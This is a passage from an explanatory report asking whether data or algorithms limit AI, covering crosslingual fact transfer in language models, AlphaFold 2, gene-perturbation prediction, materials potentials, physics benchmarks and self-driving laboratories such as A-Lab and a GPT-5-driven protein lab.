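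They call this a crosslingual knowledge barrier, but part of the drop in scores came from the unusual mixed-language format. The models chose options less often when they were not in English. Scores were lowest when only the correct option was in another language, and higher than on the all-English test when only one wrong option was in another language. GPT-4 scored 77.7% after seeing five mixed-language examples, although examples might have raised its English score too.

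In other tests, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on English documents about Harry Potter, or on English questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then asked ordinary questions about that material in five languages, one language at a time. The models did best in English each time. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text that switched between languages improved their Harry Potter scores, even in languages missing from that text. Since the text contained nothing about Harry Potter, it must have helped the models use facts they had already learned.

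Nobody can be sure that a commercial model saw a fact in only one language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch and adding 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". The models saw each fact a controlled number of times, from 0 to 1,000, in each of two languages. Gaber and colleagues then fitted

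accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model saw the fact in languages A and B. The ratio β_B / β_A is the value, when answering in A, of reading a fact once in B compared with reading it once in A. They averaged the ratio over both directions.

For English and Arabic, the ratio was 0.9% in a model with 360 million weights, so training on a fact about 110 times in one language had the same effect as training on it once in the other. In a model with 7 billion weights, the ratio was 5.9%, so it took about 17 times.

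To find out why, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. The word "bicycle", for example, had unrelated numbers in the two copies. Grammar, culture and text quality were the same, yet facts did not cross between the copies (the transfer ratio was −2.6%, which is zero allowing for noise). When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%.

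This is strong evidence for the algorithm hypothesis, because missing data cannot explain the failure. The model had built two representations of English with nearly the same structure, and a better learner could have matched them. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary, so that both languages used the same tokens, also partly fixed the problem for real languages, raising the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%.

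These models were much smaller than Gemini, and Gaber and colleagues did not test whether a reasoning skill would transfer between languages when the facts had not. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), the researchers continued a model's pretraining after removing Persian text about particular subjects. The model then answered in Persian 39.9% of the questions it could answer in English, compared with a no-transfer baseline of 26.0%. Gemini's much higher scores on ECLeKTic may reflect its size, but its training data may also have included some of the "single-language" facts from elsewhere on the web.

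### Tracing answers to their training documents

Reasoning may cross more easily because models learn it from different kinds of documents than facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions covering two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

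The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which would be far too expensive to do millions of times. Ruis and colleagues approximated the result with

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its error on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L shows how training on x would push the weights, and ∇f shows how changing the weights would affect the answer. H⁻¹ corrects for differences in how sensitive the error is to each weight. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

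Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. For the smaller model, the answer itself appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions and 7% of mathematical ones. For the larger model, it appeared for 30% of factual questions and none of the mathematical ones.

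The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation, as a formula or as computer code. For the larger model, all 20 slope questions had at least one such document among the 100 most influential. A model could therefore learn one procedure from many documents and use it with numbers it had never seen, but it could learn when a particular library opened only from a document that mentioned the date.

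Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of 5 million training documents, so the models may have relied on rarer documents outside it. They tested only simple mathematics and did not compare languages. The study also complicates the idea that reasoning is separate from knowledge. The models learned their procedures from text, so a procedure is a kind of knowledge too, as Hanson argued when he counted routines as content. Procedures are easier to supply than facts because one procedure covers many cases.

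### Where recall may fail inside the network

A common account in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks, divides a language model's layers into three stages. Early layers convert words in a particular language into concepts, middle layers work with those concepts, and late layers convert the result back into words. On this account, reasoning would cross easily between languages because they all use the same middle layers.

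Hu and colleagues recorded which neurons (small computing units) were strongly active when a model received the same question in different languages. If 100 neurons were active in each of two languages and 60 were the same, the overlap was 2 × 60 / 200, or 0.6. Overlap was higher for reasoning than for recalling facts, especially in layers 6 to 25 of 32. They suggest that models share neurons for reasoning across languages but store facts separately for each language. However, they ended every reasoning question with the same sentence, translated into each language, which could have raised the overlap.

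Swapping layers between models gives more direct evidence. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) trained copies of a model to reason in different languages, including French, Swahili and Chinese, then replaced some of the middle layers of a non-English copy with those of the English copy. The resulting model still reasoned in its own language, and most of its remaining disadvantage disappeared without further training.

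Recall could fail before a question reaches these shared layers if the model doesn't recognize a name. "Sarwadharma" looks much the same in Indonesian and German, but a Chinese question would write it in different characters. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found that five models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question used the same script as the fact's source language. Sharing a language family made no significant difference once script and reading ability were accounted for.

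When a Qwen model with 235 billion weights was then made to begin its reasoning with the name written in its original language, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% when the scripts differed and stayed at 32.7% when they matched. Name recognition therefore explains part of the gap, but more than half remained.

A model can also recall more of its stored facts by changing the language it reasons in. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of reasoning about ECLeKTic questions without changing the models' weights or giving them extra information. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 points over answering directly, and reasoning in English raised it by 9. Letting the model reason about where the fact came from and choose a language raised it by 15.

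Much of the knowledge the model seems to lack on ECLeKTic is therefore in its weights. The method helped about as much with facts that were on Wikipedia in every language tested, so a model may fail to recall a fact in the user's language even when text about it exists in that language.

### Does the skill cross, or only the question?

A model can seem to reason well in Swahili by translating the question into English, solving it in English and translating the answer back. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports that several models reason in English by default when given competition mathematics in other languages. High scores on such tests show that the models understood the questions and could reason in English, but not that they can reason equally well in every language.

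Most attempts to make models reason in the user's language have substantially reduced their accuracy, according to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that even the best large models trained to do this do not always stay in the right language. This matters to a user who cannot read English and wants to check how the model reached its answer.

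*PluraMath* (2026) reports that people who read models' solutions to mathematics problems found the reasoning less coherent in underrepresented languages. Most of the models often switched to English. Many also ran into the test's 2,000-token limit, which is stricter for languages whose words break into more tokens.

Poor comprehension can block reasoning as well. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on questions about a supplied passage, and all five did better in English. In other languages, the most common change was from a correct answer to an incomplete one. But much of the gap appeared even in Portuguese, which has plenty of text. Subtracting the difference between English and Portuguese left only about 0.016 of an average gap of 0.078, so a shortage of text seems to explain only a small part of it.

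The best evidence that language affects reasoning itself comes from games. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other with instructions in different languages. They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on six games, including noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker. The boards, cards and rules were the same in every language, but all three models played best on average in English, and Hebrew was among the weakest languages.

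They scored each language by its share of wins minus its share of losses. In noughts and crosses, Google's Gemma model averaged −0.22 with German instructions and German reasoning, and +0.25 with both in English. With German instructions and English reasoning it averaged +0.20, which recovered

(0.20 + 0.22) / (0.25 + 0.22) ≈ 89%

of the difference. The model had understood the German instructions well enough, so most of its weakness lay in reasoning in German. Spanish reasoning recovered only 17%. In poker, no change of reasoning language recovered more than half of a much smaller gap. The models were small, and nobody has published the same test with the leading models of late 2026, which may be more consistent.

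In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles, a calculation gives the best move in every position. This strategy came up much less often in two of the models' Arabic and Hebrew games than in their English ones, and they played worse in those languages. When it did come up in Arabic or Hebrew games, the model had usually switched to Latin script partway through its reasoning. The weaker play was partly a failure to recall the method, so a skill that depends on remembering a particular procedure can be as hard to access from another language as a fact.

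## Does the amount of experimental data decide where AI succeeds in science?

Some scientific problems, like the game of Nim, can be solved with a general rule that a model has to learn only once. For example, a physicist can work out how a pendulum swings from a short equation. But nobody can yet work out from an equation which genes in a cell will respond when another gene is switched off, so someone has to measure it. If knowledge limits AI, models should do well in sciences where people have already taken the measurements or written down the methods, and badly elsewhere.

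Proteins, cells, materials and theoretical physics are useful to compare because they differ widely in how much data exists and where it comes from. They also differ in how regular the problem is and how easy it is to check an answer, and either of these differences could explain AI's results instead.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take months or years. In Yudkowsky's example of an intelligence explosion, the AI's first step was to solve the problem of predicting the shape from the order of the amino acids. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem in 2020.

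That year AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have recently measured but not made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

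AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with measured structures of about 100,000 different proteins. It also used databases of protein sequences, which list the order of amino acids in each protein. Nearly all of these sequences had no measured structure. The largest database contained 2.2 billion sequences.

Evolution leaves information about a protein's shape in its sequence. Suppose two amino acids are far apart on the chain but touch when the protein folds. If a mutation makes one of them bigger, the protein may stop working unless a second mutation makes the other smaller. Over many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins and uses these patterns to infer which parts are close to each other.

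AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 added little. When Jumper and colleagues removed the largest sequence database, the average score fell by 0.4 points out of 100. Removing another large database instead lowered it by 0.7 points, and removing both lowered it by 6.1, so either database could mostly make up for the loss of the other.

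The designers also built geometry into the network. AlphaFold 2 keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and these entries have to be consistent with each other. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 9 ångströms apart. The network updates its entry for A and C using the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. A later stage treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn, and its calculations work the same way whichever direction the protein faces. The network therefore doesn't have to learn from examples that turning a protein leaves its shape unchanged.

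Finally, AlphaFold 2 trained on its own predictions. The team used a trained network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch, with 75% of its examples drawn from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. The new network was considerably more accurate.

This is consistent with the limit on what synthetic data can add, because the sequences came from real organisms and so added outside information. The new network also had a harder task: it had to predict the same structure from only some of the related sequences, while the first network had used all it could find.

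### Was it the data or the design?

Every team in CASP could download the same archive of measured protein structures, so the contest comes close to comparing methods with equal data, an experiment that robotics lacks. Several teams also used the largest sequence database, which DeepMind's team had made public. A shortage of measured structures therefore cannot explain why the next best team's error was almost three times as large as DeepMind's.

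The contest's history also suggests that design mattered. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and methods still failed on difficult proteins. Accuracy then rose sharply in 2018 and again in 2020, when teams applied deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The archive grew steadily throughout. Computing power probably wasn't decisive either, since training the final network took about 11 days on 128 specialized processor cores. However, DeepMind must have used far more computing power on designs it discarded.

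This is some of the best evidence for the algorithm hypothesis from any science, but the design needed a lot of data. If each structure took one person six months, 100,000 structures would represent 50,000 person-years of work. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) credits decades of such measurements, the gradual development of statistical methods, and DeepMind's new networks. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even after all that work, measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

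People also built knowledge into the design. They supplied the rule about triangles, which is a fact about space, so the network had less to learn from examples.

### Seven deep-learning models and an addition sum

Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and a cell uses some of them much more than others. Biologists can use a technique called CRISPR to turn one gene up or down and then measure how active all the others are. Several groups have tried to predict the results with foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, in this case measurements of millions of cells.

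Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. One test used an experiment on cancer cells that had turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs. Their main competitor was

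ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

where y₀ lists the activity of every gene in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B list it after turning up gene A or gene B alone. If some other gene has an activity of 5.0 normally, 6.0 with A turned up and 5.5 with B turned up, the formula predicts 6.5 for both together. It uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

The formula cannot predict interactions, in which two changes together have a surprising effect, so the deep-learning models could have done better there. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

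The models also had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was missing from their training experiments. None consistently beat the average of the training results. The best predictions came from a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is a table of gene activity with a row for each measured gene and a column for each gene the experimenters changed. The list b holds each measured gene's average activity. G describes each measured gene with a few numbers, P does the same for each changed gene, and W sets how the two combine.

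This model did best when P came from experiments that changed genes in another type of cell. Taking G from a foundation model pretrained on large collections of ordinary cells was only slightly better than using random numbers. Those collections hold far more cells, but nobody had changed the cells' genes, so they contain little information about the effects of changing them. The result supports the knowledge hypothesis if we measure knowledge by the amount of relevant information, not the number of cells.

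### Are the baselines really that hard to beat?

Other groups found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which the makers of one foundation model deliberately excluded from its training data. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, more recent benchmarks have looked at measures on which foundation models do better, and "the jury is still out".

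The choice of measure was also a problem in a public contest that the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, held in 2025. Teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells, after training their models on some results from the same cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat naive baselines on all the measures, and that the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. A team could raise one score by making all its predicted changes larger. Turbine, a company that competed with a much simpler kind of model, argues more optimistically in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that, with relevant data, predictions of some effects can match laboratory results almost as closely as repeated experiments match each other.

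### The 2026 contest and CellGemma

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the next contest, which was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell types for which they had seen only measurements of untreated cells. They could train on any other data they had.

The results came out in November, and DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) compares the leading teams. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263.

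Illumina had its own collection of gene-changing experiments, the Billion Cell Atlas, covering more than 200 cell types. Its lead over FlowState was about five times the gap between second and seventh place, which suggests that the extra data helped a lot. Illumina (2026) credited the collection, announcing the win as "Powered by Billion Cell Atlas". But the company has an interest in this conclusion, and it also used a statistical method that gave more weight to the most relevant earlier experiments, so the contest does not isolate the effect of data.

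FlowState's result is harder to attribute to the amount of data. The two researchers used only public results from 128 studies and spent much of their effort making experiments from different laboratories comparable. They narrowly beat Xaira, whose foundation model had trained on data from more than 37 million cells, including the company's private data.

The top five teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them for the new ones. Earlier experiments had covered almost all of the 300 test genes in at least one other cell type. But the adjustments were too small. When experimenters turned down the same gene in different cell types, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for the responses predicted by ten leading models. The models had learned what c cell types have in common but missed much of how they differ. In the validation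 round, Illumina's model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change significantly, but experiments found only 22 to 44.

Google DeepMind and its academic partners have since built a model that aims to capture such differences. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 1, 2026) describes a language model trained on 564 million cell measurements, then fine-tuned on the effects of 15,905 drugs, genetic changes and other treatments. The researchers subtracted the average response from each example, so that the model had to learn how each response differed from the average. They compared the model with eight other methods, but not with Illumina's winning entry.

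Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average and 31% for the best earlier model that covered a similar range of treatments. The achievable signal is less than perfect agreement because two runs of the same experiment differ. CellGemma also identified drugs that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to kill. Some did in laboratory tests, although the effect varied between types of cancer cell.

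Deep learning can beat the baselines, but CellGemma still misses about half of what it could predict. Wang and colleagues changed both the data and the training objective, so their main comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Cells may simply be harder to predict than proteins. A protein's sequence usually contains most of the information needed to predict its shape, while a cell's response also depends on its type, its current state and its surroundings. There are also far more cases to cover. With 20,000 genes, the number of possible pairs is

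20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 200 million

for each type of cell. Evolution has left billions of protein sequences for biologists to read, but no comparable record of how cells respond when someone changes their genes.

Funders expect more measurements to help. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced $1.8 billion in October for open biological data, computing and new ways of measuring cells. If models improve greatly with this data but without a new learning method, that would strongly support prediction 3.

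### Materials: data from calculations

Materials scientists can compute much of their training data. The forces between a material's atoms depend on how its electrons behave, which quantum mechanics describes, but solving the equations exactly is far too slow for most materials. Researchers instead use an approximation called density-functional theory (DFT), which calculates the density of the electrons rather than following each one. Databases now hold millions of these calculations. Each gives the energy of one arrangement of atoms and usually the force on every atom. With three force components per atom, a 50-atom arrangement can supply one energy and 150 force components.

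Researchers use this data to train machine-learning potentials, which are models that predict the energy E from the positions of the atoms. The force on atom i is then

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

where rᵢ is the atom's position. In other words, each atom feels a push in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. By moving the atoms a tiny distance and recalculating the forces, over and over, a computer can simulate a metal melting or charged atoms moving through a battery.

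*Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) reports that these models can now replace DFT for a growing number of tasks, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. This is a major success for synthetic data, but the models also inherit DFT's mistakes. Their total error is

model − reality = (model − DFT) + (DFT − reality)

Training on more DFT calculations can bring a model closer to DFT, but it can't correct DFT's own errors. If DFT overestimates a crystal's width by 1%, a model that agrees with DFT to within 0.1% will still overestimate the width by about 1%, however many calculations it trains on.

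*UniFFBench* (2025) compared models' predictions with laboratory measurements, including how strongly materials resist stretching and shearing. It found that models with good scores on the usual benchmarks did not reliably match experiments. Those benchmarks are circular, because researchers train models on DFT results and then test them on more DFT results.

The way researchers run DFT can cause further errors. Some databases apply a correction only to certain combinations of elements, which creates sudden jumps in energy that a model has trouble learning. Databases also use different settings, so when a model is trained on one database and tested on another, its errors may come more from the difference in settings than from flaws in the model.

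Measurements can correct some of this. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained a group of models on several kinds of quantum calculation, then adjusted how they combined the models to match measured properties of simple materials and molecules. The combination also predicted the density and structure of liquids, which were not used in the adjustment, as accurately as the best quantum method available. Prediction 4 implies this result, because the models could learn from the calculations only what DFT gets right about the world, and the rest had to come from experiments.

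A chemist could not work out how to make a material from an energy calculation alone, even a perfect one. A standard density functional theory (DFT) calculation describes a flawless crystal at absolute zero, while a sample from a furnace has defects and impurities. The structure with the lowest energy is also not always the one that forms. Graphite is slightly more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds do not turn into graphite. Whether carbon becomes graphite or diamond depends on the temperature, the pressure and the steps along the way, as well as on laboratory skill that chemists rarely write down.

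### Theoretical physics: the methods are already written down

Theoretical physicists can often get an answer without new measurements. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists and gave them to AI systems that could write and run programs. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

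Most of the problems extend a known result. In one, the solver has to take a published calculation about a stretched-out black hole in five dimensions, adapt the equations to four, and write a program to solve them. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues made the answers easy to check by asking for specific numbers. They first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong, but the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

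Astra answered 46 problems correctly without web access, which suggests that it has memorized much of the physics literature, since some of the problems depend on formulas a person would have to look up. That fits the knowledge hypothesis, because most of the knowledge needed for theoretical physics exists as text.

But access to the literature was not enough for weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 25 problems without web search and only 27 with it. On the black-hole problem, two other models found the right formulas but used the five-dimensional versions without adapting them. DeepSeek also seems to know ordinary physics well, since it scores 88.2% on *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, close to Astra's 90.4%. It therefore probably struggled with the research questions because it lacked skill in using what it knew or could find, which favours the algorithm hypothesis.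 However, Astra may have gained that skill by training on more physics, and finding a paper about a technique is not the same as having learned it.

The results come from one run per model. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that answers had leaked. The test also leaves out much of what theorists do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. As of October 2026, AI systems working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

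In the one problem that Astra never solved, it had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This is closer to experimental science, where researchers have measurements and must find the law behind them. But it is only one problem, and its wording was unusually tricky.

### Data, structure or checking?

The amount of data alone does not explain why AlphaFold 2 came much closer to matching experiments than CellGemma did. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 100,000 measured structures, and CellGemma from 564 million cell measurements.

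Ease of checking explains some of the difference. A physics calculation can be checked against a number, while researchers still disagree about how to score predictions about cells. But researchers tested both AlphaFold 2 and the cell models against measurements not used to train them, so having a check was not enough for success. In materials science, the easiest check was misleading because it compared calculations with other calculations.

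The structure of the problem probably matters most. A few laws of physics, or patterns that recur across thousands of related proteins, let a model apply what it learns from one case to many others. Nobody knows whether similarly simple rules govern how different cells respond. If they do, a better algorithm might find them in existing data, as the algorithm hypothesis predicts. If each cell type instead has many peculiarities, researchers will have to measure them.

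| Problem | Amount of data | Source of data | How researchers check answers | Outcome | Prediction supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 100,000 measured structures and 2.2 billion sequences | Laboratory measurements and natural sequences | Comparison with newly measured structures | Close to experimental accuracy for most proteins | Partly 1, because accuracy falls when related sequences are few. AlphaFold 2's lead over teams with the same structures favours the algorithm hypothesis |
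| Cell responses | Hundreds of millions of cells, but only a small share of possible treatments | Laboratory experiments | Comparison with experiments, which are noisy | CellGemma recovers 49% of the achievable signal, against 33% for the average response | Partly 1, because relevant experiments help more than measurements of ordinary cells. Prediction 3 is still open |
| Materials | Millions of calculations and far fewer measurements | Approximate quantum mechanics | Usually more calculations, sometimes experiments | Good agreement with calculations, less reliable agreement with experiments | 4 |
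| Theoretical physics | A large published literature | Human writing | Comparison with a known numerical answer | Astra solves 49 of 50 problems | Evidence against 2, because Astra solves far more than weaker models that can search the same papers |

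## Can AI produce the experimental data it lacks?

AlphaFold 2 and CellGemma learned from existing measurements. In a self-driving laboratory, a model also chooses new experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the model learns from the results, much as a robot can learn from its own attempts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle.

1. The system represents what it knows so far, for example as a probability for each possible explanation.
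2. It selects the next experiment.
3. Software turns that choice into instructions for the equipment.
4. The equipment runs the experiment.
5. Instruments measure the result and software analyses it.
6. The system updates its probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

### Choosing an informative experiment

One way to select an experiment is to calculate how much each option would reduce uncertainty on average. This is its expected information gain,

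EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, x)]

where θ is the unknown fact, x is the experiment and y is its result. H measures uncertainty in bits, and E averages over the results that might occur.

Suppose exactly one of 16 additives makes a reaction work, and all 16 are equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Testing one additive at random will probably rule out only that one, so the expected gain is 0.34 bits. Testing a mixture of eight gains 1 bit, because eight candidates remain whether the reaction works or not. Four such tests always find the additive, while testing them one at a time takes 8.4 tests on average.

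Choosing good experiments takes knowledge as well as calculation. For example, if one additive can block another, a mixture may fail even though it contains the right additive. A chemist who knew this would design a different test.

Many self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks experiments whose outcomes look promising or uncertain. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compared this method with a language model at mixing dyes to match a target colour. The language model needed fewer attempts, but it had probably already learned the simple textbook rule for how mixed dyes absorb light, which an ordinary optimizer would have to discover.

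Real research decisions are much harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics and had them choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This favours the algorithm hypothesis, since the agents failed to use what they knew. But the criteria reflect what the laboratories decided, which may not always have been the best choice.

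### A-Lab and the problem of false discoveries

In 2023 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. A-Lab planned its recipes using calculations and published research. It identified the products by X-ray diffraction, which uses the way a sample scatters X-rays to work out how its atoms are arranged. But an unfamiliar diffraction pattern can come from either a new material or a mixture of two different crystals, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University.

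*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used A-Lab as an example of the pitfalls in discovering materials. In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that reduced A-Lab's total to 36 compounds. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand and found the results for four compounds inconclusive, and they removed another compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

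Mistakes like these are especially harmful in a closed loop, because the system uses the wrong results to choose its next experiments. Control experiments can catch some of them. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google system that seemed to have found a better molecule until a control showed that the molecule did not recognize its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Scientists still reviewed its designs and supervised the robot.

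### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a much larger search by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells rather than with living cells. Its many ingredients affect one another, so finding a cheap recipe is difficult.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design mixtures for making a test protein and Ginkgo's robots try them. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, and produced 27% more per litre.

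Besides loading the machines, people wrote all the robots' protocols, improved the cell extract, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier recipe. Results improved sharply in that round, but so many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much each helped.

Some of the saving came from quantities that GPT-5 did not choose. The mixtures normally contained 25% cell extract, compared with 30% in the earlier recipe, and about 40% less DNA. Those two ingredients made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. Smith and colleagues also took the earlier recipe's results from another laboratory's paper, so differences between the laboratories could account for part of the gain.

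The project still shows that experiments can supply knowledge a model lacks. GPT-5 started without example recipes, and before it had access to the paper with the earlier recipe, it recommended several of that recipe's important ingredients. It evidently knew a lot of biochemistry, but it needed thousands of measurements to find mixtures that beat the record. The new knowledge may be narrow, though. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six reached levels visible on a standard test.

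A search with fewer variables can need far fewer experiments. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), language models operated equipment that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. In 18 autonomous experiments, the system found that crystals formed only above a sharp temperature threshold and grew best between 650 and 690 °C. It also wrote an explanation that people could test, whereas an ordinary optimizer might have returned only the best settings.

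### What better reasoning cannot shorten

Each protein mixture usually had to incubate for 20 hours. If planning a round took one hour and preparing and measuring the samples took three, the whole cycle would take 24 hours, and a model that planned instantly would shorten it only to 23. In the dye experiment, the equipment completed 288 cycles in a little over 24 hours, or about five minutes each.

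The protein project took six months, but its six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation if all the mixtures in each round had incubated together. Better automation could therefore have made the project much faster before the reaction time became the main constraint.

Instrument capacity also affects how long experiments take. When the laboratory was busy, some mixtures stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Running tests in parallel helps, and *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes equipment that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. But the results of one test can't inform the design of others running at the same time. In the additive example, a chemist can avoid this problem by planning four overlapping mixtures in advance, so that each additive is in a different combination of them. All four can incubate together, and the pattern of successes identifies the right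 additive after one round. This design saves tests and time, but the chemist still has to wait 20 hours for the answer.

Noise means that experimenters have to repeat tests. If identical samples typically vary by a fraction s, and two recipes differ by a fraction d, then the number of samples of each recipe needed to make the difference twice its standard error (a common threshold for ruling out chance) is about

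n = 8 (s / d)²

In the first round of the protein project, results for some identical samples varied by more than 40%. At that level, detecting a 20% improvement would take about 32 samples of each recipe. Ginkgo's staff reduced the typical variation to 17%, which cuts the number to six. Even with that reduction, detecting a 5% improvement would take more than 90.

Every repeat also uses up materials, which Smith and colleagues say cost more than staff in an automated laboratory. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that even a slow and expensive biomedical test may give only part of the answer.

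Some questions take years to answer, no matter how many instruments are available. A trial testing whether a drug prevents cancer from returning within five years has to follow patients for five years. Researchers could get an answer sooner if they found an early sign in the blood that reliably predicted relapse, and better reasoning might help them find one. But they would first need data from patients whose outcomes they already knew.

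### Skills that papers leave out

Scientists also rely on tacit knowledge, practical knowledge that they rarely write down. Published recipes for growing crystals, for example, often fail in a different furnace because its shape and gas flow differ. 机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026) describes a Google project in which researchers told Gemini how their furnace worked. Gemini then planned how to grow three very thin semiconductors, and all three grew on the first attempt, including two that the team had never made in that furnace.

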